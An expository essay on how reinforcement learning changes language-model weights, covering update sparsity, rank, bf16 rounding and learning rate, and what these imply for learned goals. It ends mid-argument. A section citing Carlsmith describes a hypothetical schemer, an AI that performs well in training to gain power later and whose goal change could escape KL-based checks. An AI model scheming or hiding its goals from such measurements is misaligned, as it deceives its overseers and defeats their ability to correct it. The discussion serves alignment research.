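# How Much Reinforcement Learning Changes a Language Model: Sparse and Low-Rank Updates, and What They Imply for Learned Goals

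## What fine-tuning changes, and five ways to call a change small

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but is awkward to use, so they fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data until it reliably follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of fine-tuning in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the answers that earn higher rewards more likely.

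RL can greatly change what a model does, and it seems to do so while changing the model's weights very little. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL leaves most of the weights as they were. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that RL works just as well when it trains only a tiny add-on of rank 1. But a change can be small in several senses, and a change that is small in one sense can be as large as possible in another. Any inference about the goals a model has acquired depends on which sense is meant.

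### Weights, and two ways of training them

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are in weight matrices, rectangular tables that the model multiplies by one list of numbers to produce another. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has six weight matrices: four in the attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and two in the feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. An attention matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288, so it has about 151 million weights.

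Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, where W comes from the starting model (the model at the beginning of that training stage) and ΔW is the update. The starting model for RL can be a base model or one that has already been fine-tuned. DeepSeek ran RL directly on a base model to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but for DeepSeekMath it started RL from a model it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. A small update in one stage is not evidence of how much earlier stages changed the model.

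In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies example answers and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. For a prompt x and a given answer y, it raises

$$\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where θ stands for all the weights and π_θ for the probabilities that the model assigns. RL researchers call π_θ the policy. Every token of the example counts, including tokens that the starting model would hardly ever have chosen.

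RL has no example answer to copy. The model samples an answer, something scores it, and the score decides whether that answer becomes more or less likely. In RL with verifiable rewards the scorer is an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests. The basic method is the policy gradient, which *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out in this form:

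$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer y more likely. The factor in front of it is the reward r(y) minus a baseline b, typically the average reward. This difference is the simplest version of the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

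Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many of the experiments on small updates use. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

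Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are correct, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The DeepSeekMath run used groups of 64, which makes such ties rarer. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that the token stops contributing to a batch's update once its probability has moved by a set fraction.

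The original version of GRPO includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but many later runs drop it. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, and *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) omits it when comparing RL with SFT. Whether a run includes the penalty matters because it is unsurprising that a model stays near its starting point when the training objective penalizes it for moving away.

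*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and RL as the same gradient formula, with different choices for the source of the text and the coefficient on each token. SFT uses a fixed dataset and a coefficient of 1. GRPO uses on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model in training, and the advantage as the coefficient. So when RL produces a smaller change than SFT, either the data source or the coefficient could be responsible.

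### Comparing a model before and after

Four pieces of vocabulary make the comparison exact.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q agree, and it grows when q gives little probability to outcomes that are common under p. Its value depends on the order of p and q. If p splits evenly between two answers and q splits 90 to 10, KL(p‖q) is 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37. For a starting model π₀ and a fine-tuned model π, Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(π₀‖π) the forward divergence and KL(π‖π₀) the reverse.

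The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each a column multiplied by a row and scaled by a strength called its singular value. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values. Computed values are almost never exactly zero, so researchers count only those above a chosen tolerance, and this count is called the numerical rank. Effective rank measures how many directions account for most of the matrix's size. A matrix with singular values of 10, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has numerical rank 4 if the tolerance is below 0.01, but its effective rank is roughly 1.

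Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning that caps the rank in advance. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, so their product has rank at most r. The constant α sets the scale. B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model until training begins. For a GPT-3 attention matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 151 million.

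Finally, most models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. The next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the stored value at 1.

With these in hand, "small" can mean any of five things:

1. Few weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as the share of weights that are the same before and after training, so high sparsity means few changes. A sparse update does not make a sparse model: the weights that stay put are mostly not zero.
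2. Low rank. The update acts in few directions, however many individual weights it touches.
3. Few trainable numbers needed. Training can reach a given level of performance while adjusting only a handful of free numbers. This is a fact about a task and a starting model. It does not describe the ΔW that unrestricted training would produce.
4. Small norm. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, set against the norm of W itself.
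5. Small KL divergence from the starting model's behaviour. This ignores the weights and compares outputs, so it has a value only relative to some set of prompts.

Two updates to a 4×4 matrix are enough to pull these apart:

$$
0.1\,I = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0&0&0\\ 0&0.1&0&0\\ 0&0&0.1&0\\ 0&0&0&0.1 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1 \end{pmatrix}
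$$

| | 0.1 × identity | 0.1 everywhere (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries changed | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Singular values | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rank | 4 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Trainable numbers, given the pattern | 1 | 1 |

The identity-shaped update is the sparser of the two but has full rank, while E has no zero entries and has rank 1. Each is a fixed pattern multiplied by one number, so anyone who knew the pattern beforehand could train either update with a single parameter.

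The two updates also differ in their effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose the matrix is the last one in a tiny model, and its four outputs are scores for four tokens, which the model exponentiates and normalises to get probabilities. For any input, E adds the same amount to all four scores. Normalising cancels this addition, so the probabilities don't change and the KL divergence is exactly zero. The identity-shaped update changes a quarter as many entries and has half the norm, but it does alter the probabilities. If the four tokens started with equal probabilities and the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), the first token's probability rises from 25% to about 27%.

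In real updates, too, a low rank does not imply a small norm. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 with adapters of different ranks and compared the norms for a query matrix, one of the four weight matrices in attention. The original matrix had a norm of 61.95. The rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91 and the rank-64 update had a norm of 3.57, so the lower-rank update was nearly twice as large.

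### Small changes before RL: intrinsic dimension

The idea that training needs few degrees of freedom is older than the work on RL updates. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* with a toy problem. The problem is to choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on through ten groups. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions, and the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 minus 990, or 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion* (2026) uses the same subtraction in its formal definition.

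Nobody can do this calculation for a neural network, so Li and colleagues estimated it by experiment. They froze the initial weights θ₀, drew a random matrix P, and trained only a short list z of d numbers, setting the weights to θ₀ + Pz. They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. For a network of 199,210 weights that reads handwritten digits, d was about 750. When they shuffled the labels and trained a larger network to memorise them, d rose to 190,000, which is some evidence that d tracks the difficulty of the task. They also tried control tasks with rewards, where 4 numbers were enough to balance a pendulum, 700 to make a simulated humanoid walk, and 6,000 to play the video game Pong. All these networks learned from scratch, and the reward tasks did not always need a smaller d than the supervised ones.

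*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) extended the experiment to SFT of pretrained language models. With RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, training 207 numbers was enough to reach the 90% mark on a task of judging whether two sentences paraphrase each other. The number needed tended to be lower for larger models, and it fell steadily over the course of pretraining. The paper interprets this number as a description length, meaning that the better the starting model, the less has to be added to specify a new task. The 90% mark is lenient. If full training gets 85% of answers right, 76.5% passes, and guessing on a yes-or-no question already gets half. But random directions are a crude choice, so the true minimum could be lower.

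Hu and colleagues based LoRA on these results, guessing that the update itself would have low rank. With rank-1 adapters on two attention matrices per layer, GPT-3 scored 73.4% at translating questions into database queries. Rank 64 gave 73.5%, and training every weight gave 73.8%. Hu and colleagues did not expect this to hold for every task, and suggested that one in a language missing from pretraining would need a much higher rank. Still, by 2021 it was clear that SFT can often work with very few trainable parameters. Needing few trainable parameters therefore distinguishes RL from SFT only if RL needs even fewer.

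### The smallest-modification hypothesis

A low intrinsic dimension means that a solution exists within a small set of changes to the model. It does not determine which solution training reaches when every weight is free to move. The smallest-modification hypothesis is that, among the changes to the starting model that earn the reward, training tends to reach the smallest, on a stated measure.

The last four words matter, as the toy problem with 1,000 numbers shows. Suppose a group of a hundred numbers has to increase its sum by 1. Adding 1 to a single number is the sparsest solution, and the change has a norm of 1. Adding 0.01 to each number changes all hundred, but the norm is only 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error finds the second solution because every number in the group gets the same update. It therefore minimizes the norm of the change while changing as many weights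 as possible. The five ways to call a change small are five different hypotheses, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

Shenfeld and colleagues defend the version that uses KL divergence. They argue that many policies can solve a new task, and that RL ends up at one close to the original in KL because it only reweights answers that the model already gives with some probability. SFT, by contrast, can pull the model towards whatever distribution the examples come from. They support this with experiments and with a theorem for a simplified setting in which answers are rewarded as either right or wrong. RL could still change the model more than the task requires, since a policy close to the original is not necessarily the closest one that solves the task.

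A learned goal is what a trained model's behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations unlike its training. Many different goals could produce the same high reward during training, so the reward alone does not determine which one a model learns. If training also favours small changes to the model, that might help determine the goal. The hopeful reading is that RL leaves the starting model's dispositions mostly in place and adds only what the task requires.

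Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a much more worrying possibility, which he calls the "nearest max-reward goal" story. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. Carlsmith argues that because a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, turning a model into a schemer might be the easiest way for training to improve its performance. He also raises the objection that training moves in small steps, each of which would have to improve the reward.

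This story concerns how close goals are to each other, which none of the five measures captures. Carlsmith supposes that both schemers and non-schemers would need detailed internal representations of concepts such as honesty, human values and reward, so they might differ mainly in which concept guides their motivations. If so, a slight edit to the weights could change a model's goal. KL divergence on the training prompts could also miss the change, since a schemer that performs well on them may give the same answers as a sincere model.

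## How many weights change, and how rounding affects the count

The first of the five measures is the easiest to check, because anyone can download a model as it stood before and after RL, compare the two files weight by weight, and count how many values are the same. Mukherjee and colleagues studied ten public models and concluded that RL leaves most weights unchanged. That is true of the files but misleading about the training, because nearly every weight moves during RL, and most move too little for a 16-bit file to record the change.

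### Counting the unchanged weights

As a formula, for n weights with values θ⁰ before training and θ¹ after it, update sparsity is

$$\mathrm{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n},$$

where the double bars with a subscript 0 stand for the number of nonzero entries. Mukherjee and colleagues count two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, or 10⁻⁵. By this rule, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were the same after RL. After SFT, the figure was only 6% to 15%.

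Four of the ten models trained on their own sampled answers, which is RL in the narrow sense, and the range for these four is 68.5% to 86.0%. The developers of the other six used methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. The table lists eight of the ten models, along with a stricter count from the paper's appendix, which treats two values as equal only if they are within 10⁻⁸ of each other.

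| Model after training | Method | Learns from its own answers? | Unchanged (within 10⁻⁵) | Unchanged (within 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | GRPO | yes | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | yes | 86.0% | not given |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | yes | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B PRIME | PRIME | yes | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | no | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | no | 95.2% | 87.6% |
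| Eurus 7B KTO | KTO | no | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B ORPO (beta) | ORPO | no | 76.9% | 73.2% |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the tolerance. The highest, 96.0%, falls to 71.8% on the strict count, and Math-Shepherd drops from 80.8% to 52.5%. The appendix also lists a second ORPO model at 53.2% even on the lenient count, well below the paper's stated minimum of 68.5%. More than half of the weights are still unchanged in every model in the appendix, but in a few models the share is only slightly above half.

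DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most surprising case. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO for more than 8,000 steps, with no SFT beforehand, and 86.0% of its weights still came out the same. (It has 671 billion weights, so the other 14% is about 94 billion.)

Mukherjee and colleagues also tracked the count across 21 checkpoints from a single training run with PRIME, an RL method that rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers. Sparsity fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 80%. About 72% of the weights never changed, 20% ended up with new values, and 8% changed but later returned to their starting values. They concluded that RL updates a small, consistent subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

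### Retraining only the changed weights

If the effect of full training comes entirely from the subnetwork, training the subnetwork alone should produce the same model. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues ran full training and noted which weights changed. They then retrained the starting model with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed in the first run. They did this test once with DPO and once with PRIME.

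The restricted runs, which froze most of the weights, scored at least as well as the full ones. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 over five tests, compared with 40.3 for the full run. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2 on 500 competition maths problems, compared with 69.8 for the full run. The PRIME difference is 12 problems, which is within the range of chance, so it is safer to treat the results as equal than to conclude that the restricted runs did better.

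They also claim that the two runs arrive at nearly the same weights. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the weights matched between the full and restricted runs with DPO, and 90.5% with PRIME. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all of them matched.

The match rates of 94.0% (DPO) and 90.5% (PRIME) are less impressive than they look because they include weights outside the subnetwork. Those weights did not change in the full run and were frozen in the restricted run, so they match by construction. In the public models trained with similar recipes, 81.4% (DPO) and 77.0% (PRIME) of the weights did not change. If the retraining runs were similar, frozen weights account for most of the matches, and among the weights that could move, about two thirds matched with DPO and three fifths with PRIME.

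The 100% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many weights of the untrained starting model would also match the fully trained one at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The appendix stops at 10⁻⁵, so it doesn't give this number, but the starting models already match at 81.4% and 77.0% of their weights at that tolerance. Loosening the tolerance can raise the share steeply. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, it rises from 53.2% to 80.8% for Math-Shepherd and from 73.1% to 96.0% for Eurus KTO.

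The learning rate supports the same conclusion. Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. Both retraining runs used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, so a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴. I expect that a large majority of the starting model's weights, perhaps nearly all, would pass the test too. Without a count of how many do, the perfect match is very weak evidence that the two runs converged.

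### How bf16 hides small changes

The main objection to the subnetwork account is that bf16 is too coarse to record most of the weights' movement. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates how far a weight must move before its stored value changes. Between any power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 (about 0.0156) and 1/32 (about 0.0313), where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. The weight must move about half that gap, or 0.00006, before it rounds to a neighbouring value. The paper's rule of thumb for weights of any size is to divide the weight by 256, which gives a slightly higher threshold of 0.00008.

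At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, one typical Adam step moves the weight by 0.000003. The stored value changes only after 26 such steps in the same direction by the rule of thumb, or about 20 by the exact spacing. A weight of 0.2 needs roughly ten times as many. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, about 95% to 98% of weights were too large for one typical step to change their stored value.

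The small steps can still add up, because standard mixed-precision training keeps two copies of each weight. The optimizer updates a 32-bit copy (float32), and the model computes with a copy rounded to bf16. If a training run keeps only the bf16 copy, any step below the threshold is lost.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many weight updates are lost to rounding. They trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with GRPO on maths problems and compared the bf16 values before and after each of 400 steps. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The widespread gradients are evidence against the idea that most of the network is inert.

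Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked at both copies directly in a model with 30 billion weights. They compared the weights before and after each transfer from the machines that train the model to the machines that generate its answers. In a GRPO run, the share of values that changed depended almost entirely on the number format:

| Number format | Share of values that changed |
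|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit, finer steps than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

All four rows describe the same training. Four other RL set-ups gave almost the same result in bf16, with 0.60% to 0.70% of values changing.

These measurements cover one step or one transfer, whereas the public models had been through whole training runs. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the missing control. They found sparse updates when they trained in bf16, but when they repeated the training in float32, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically. They report this only briefly and give no percentages, but the result fits the measurements above. It also means that most weights did not have to stay exactly the same for the model to reach the reward.

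### A better count

A fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ handles rounding poorly because the gap between neighbouring bf16 values depends on the size of the weight. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. It passes through more than a hundred bf16 values, but the fixed rule counts it as unchanged. The rule therefore misses changes in the smallest weights, which change most easily. This probably explains why some figures in the first table drop so far on the strict count.

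The same spacing is another reason to discount the perfect match at 10⁻⁴. For weights below about 0.0156, neighbouring bf16 values are at most 0.00006 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still match within 10⁻⁴. The median weight is about 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size as the models in the retraining experiments, so the test cannot detect a change of one bf16 value in more than half of its weights.

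Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one proportional to the weight, chosen so that two values count as equal only if their bf16 versions are identical. In a newer set of public models, they found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

With a proper count, RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does, though its updates look less sparse than they did. In three of the twelve RL models, more than half of the weights had changed. Two long runs on a mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following left the fewest weights unchanged, at 38.4% and 36.3%. Three other runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting model, each on maths or code alone, left 45.5% to 53.8% unchanged. Longer or broader training seems to change more weights, but these runs differ in too many ways to tell which of the two matters.

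The most useful comparison in the recount is between two models that started from the same 14-billion-weight base and reached similar scores in maths. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged. The starting model and performance can't explain this gap, but the learning rate might.

### The learning rate

RL usually runs at a lower learning rate than SFT because large updates make it unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, training broke down at learning rates above about 5×10⁻⁶. Zhu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ in their RL runs. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, compared with about 6 steps at 10⁻⁵. A tenfold difference in learning rate could therefore produce a large difference in sparsity even if RL and SFT pushed the weights in the same way.

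Mukherjee and colleagues did not control for this. They compared models that other groups had trained, and they note that the exact training settings were not always available. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran a more careful test, though they used distillation instead of RL. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. It involves no reward, but the experimenter can choose whether the student or the teacher writes the training text and hold everything else fixed. The researchers trained students with 1 billion weights for 150 steps on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 10⁻⁶.

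Between 85.3% and 89.6% of the weights were unchanged at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and between 51.9% and 60.0% at 5×10⁻⁵. On the arithmetic task, which was also run at rates in between, sparsity fell roughly linearly as the learning rate rose. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text made much less difference, and the teacher's text gave updates at least as sparse as the student's in every matched comparison. This fits poorly with the explanation given by Mukherjee and colleagues, who attribute sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself.

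The distillation results show that training without any reward can leave nearly 90% of weights unchanged, and that a fivefold change in learning rate can change that share by about 30 percentage points. But 150 steps of distillation are very different from thousands of steps of RL, so the results do not show that the learning rate explains the whole gap between RL and SFT. None of these studies counts changed weights in RL and SFT runs with the same starting model, learning rate and number of steps, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to RL itself.

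### What rounding leaves unexplained

Rounding hides small movements but doesn't explain why they stay small. If training keeps a float32 copy of the weights, steps in a consistent direction soon add up to a change in the rounded value. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 8,000 typical steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.008, which is more than a hundred times the movement needed to change the rounded value of a weight of 0.02. If a weight looks unchanged after a run of that length, its steps must have mostly cancelled out or been far smaller than the learning rate.

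Zhu and colleagues give a similar reply to the rounding objection. Their training software accumulates gradients and keeps the optimizer's records in float32, so they argue that low precision amplifies the sparsity but is not its underlying cause. They attribute the sparsity to a consistent bias in RL towards changing some parts of a pretrained model and not others. Their claim about precision seems right, but the count of changed weights does not by itself establish a bias. Evidence for a bias has to come from where the changes fall, because uniform movement would also produce sparsity. If every weight moved by 0.00001, the small weights would change in bf16 and the large ones would not.

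The sparse count is accurate for the weights a model uses when it runs in bf16. The model uses only the rounded values, so a change that rounding removes has no effect on its output. While training a model with 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky therefore sent the machines that generate answers only the values that had changed since the last transfer. The average transfer was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and the receiving machines reconstructed the weights exactly.

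The strongest new evidence that RL can work with very few changes comes from replacing Adam. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained models with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result. Adam also divides by the typical size of each weight's recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Researchers have long considered SGD a bad choice for language models. In RL it did about as well as Adam, and it changed far fewer weights:

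| RL run | Average score, Adam | Average score, SGD | Unchanged, Adam | Unchanged, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 69.5 | 70.0 | 91.30% | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 58.2 | 56.8 | 91.09% | 99.94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles of rising difficulty | 57.1 | 56.5 | 86.69% | 99.84% |

For the 8-billion-weight model, 0.01% is about 800,000 weights. On programming tasks, SGD outscored Adam by more than 8 points on average. When the 2026 study replaced GRPO with PPO, an older RL algorithm, sparsity under SGD was again above 99.9%.

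Rounding also contributes to these numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they would not expect sparse gradients with unlimited precision. The count also uses the old tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so it misses some changes in very small weights. SGD's learning rate of 0.1 is not comparable to Adam's 10⁻⁶, because Adam divides by the typical gradient size, which makes its effective rate between 1 and 10 for most weights. For the same gradient, SGD therefore moves most weights 10 to 100 times less than Adam does, and rounding hides more of the movement. SGD reached a similar reward at a learning rate of 1, and a sparsity count at that rate would help show how much of the sparsity comes from rounding.

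Even so, the models learned just as well when most of their weights barely moved, so much of the movement under Adam must be unnecessary for the reward, including many of the changes large enough to show up in bf16. Adam changed 8.7% of the weights in Qwen3-8B to reach a score that SGD reached by changing about 0.01%, and in float32 ordinary RL changes nearly all of them. This counts against the smallest-modification hypothesis if "smallest" means the fewest changed weights.

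## Which weights change, and why those

Rounding alone makes a small weight more likely than a large one to register as changed. Researchers have compared where the changes fall in different runs to find out whether RL also favours particular weights for other reasons. Runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights, but the few direct comparisons suggest that they push those weights in unrelated directions. The changes also tend to miss the weights that contribute most to a matrix's principal (strongest) directions, but this tendency mostly disappears when an RL update is as large as a typical SFT update.

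### Same weights, different directions

Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with DPO, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. When they varied the seed, the data and the algorithm together, 59.1% of the weights that a DPO run changed also changed in a run with PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

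Zhu and colleagues found similar agreement among five public models that different teams had trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting model. For pairs of these models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they examined, this ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along whole rows of some attention matrices and whole columns of others. In their own training run, the stripes were visible after 240 steps and still there after 1,200.

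This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs start from the same weights, and even tiny random movements would show up as changes in the same small weights every time. The chance figures are too low because they assume every weight is equally likely to change. The stripes may have a cause beyond rounding, unless whole rows of the starting matrix happen to hold small weights.

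In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of the updates in two pairs of public maths models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposite ones. Within each pair, the updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer.

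The two findings are compatible because overlap ignores the sign and size of each change. Suppose one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another changes the same four by (+1, −1, +1, −1). The overlap is perfect, but the cosine similarity is zero. With millions of weights, two updates that change the same weights but have random signs almost always have a cosine similarity very close to zero.

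Two orthogonal updates of equal size leave the trained models about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the starting model. This is some evidence against the smallest-modification hypothesis, if "smallest" means smallest norm. If there were a single smallest update for improving at maths and training reliably found it, the models in each pair should have ended up close together. But they were trained with different recipes, and two runs of the same recipe with different seeds might produce models that are closer to each other.

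Wu and colleagues also merged models by combining their updates. Merging two SFT models gave a higher score on grade-school maths problems than the average of the two originals, while merging two RL models gave a lower one. They suggest that each RL run finds its own shortcut. That is possible, but two updates can have a low cosine without it. If a tenth of each update's squared norm came from a shared, useful component and the rest was unrelated movement, the cosine would be only 0.1.

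### Training on the model's own text

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to on-policy data. They argue that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already gives a high probability. Their evidence comes from cases in which the training method and the source of the text come apart:

| Training | Text close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
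| SFT on the model's own correct answers | yes | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated with fresh answers | yes | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | yes | 81.4% |
| DPO on unfamiliar data (two models) | no | 6.8% and 7.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | no | 6.8% |

SFT can therefore be as sparse as RL, and a preference method such as DPO can be as dense as ordinary SFT. Explicit restraints on training seem to matter much less. Mukherjee and colleagues ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty and gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each step. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with these restraints and 68.8% without them.

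On-policy distillation helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the reward. The student model writes the text, as in RL, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token. If RL updates are sparse because a pass-or-fail reward carries little information, on-policy distillation should produce dense updates, since its feedback is more detailed.

On-policy distillation changes more weights than RL but far fewer than SFT. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied RL and on-policy distillation to the same 8-billion-weight model, using maths prompts from the same source. RL left 77.2% of the weights unchanged, and distillation left 51.6% unchanged. The SFT stage that had produced the starting model left only 8.1% unchanged.

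*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison with SFT, using the same 1.5-billion-weight starting model and the same teacher for on-policy distillation and SFT. Distillation left 83.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on a fixed set of answers left 26.6% unchanged. Other researchers had trained the teacher, DeepScaleR, with RL from that same starting model. Of the weights that distillation changed, 67.5% had also changed in DeepScaleR, about three times the share expected by chance.

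Still, on-policy data does not guarantee a sparse update. Yu and colleagues found that only 34.7% of the weights were unchanged in JustRL, another RL model from the same starting point. When they used JustRL as the teacher for on-policy distillation, 69.8% of the student's weights were unchanged, so a teacher with a dense update can produce a student with a sparse one.

On-policy data is also not necessary for sparse updates. Piskorz and colleagues held the learning rate fixed in their distillation experiments, and training on the teacher's text gave updates at least as sparse as training on the student's own text. The ablation by Mukherjee and colleagues mixes public models with their own runs and does not control for the learning rate in this way. On-policy data probably helps keep updates small, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 7% and 91%.

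### Weights that barely affect the output

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, try to explain why on-policy training gives most weights only a small gradient. They use a measure of sensitivity called the diagonal Fisher information. For weight i, it is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

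A weight has low Fisher information if changing it slightly hardly affects the probabilities of the answers the model itself writes. The formula does not include the reward, so researchers can compute Fisher information before training starts.

The expected RL gradient for a weight is the average of two things multiplied together: the advantage, and the derivative inside the brackets above. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of such an average:

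$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(r-\bar r)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{F_i},$$

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1, the first factor is at most 0.5, so a weight with low Fisher information must have a small expected gradient.

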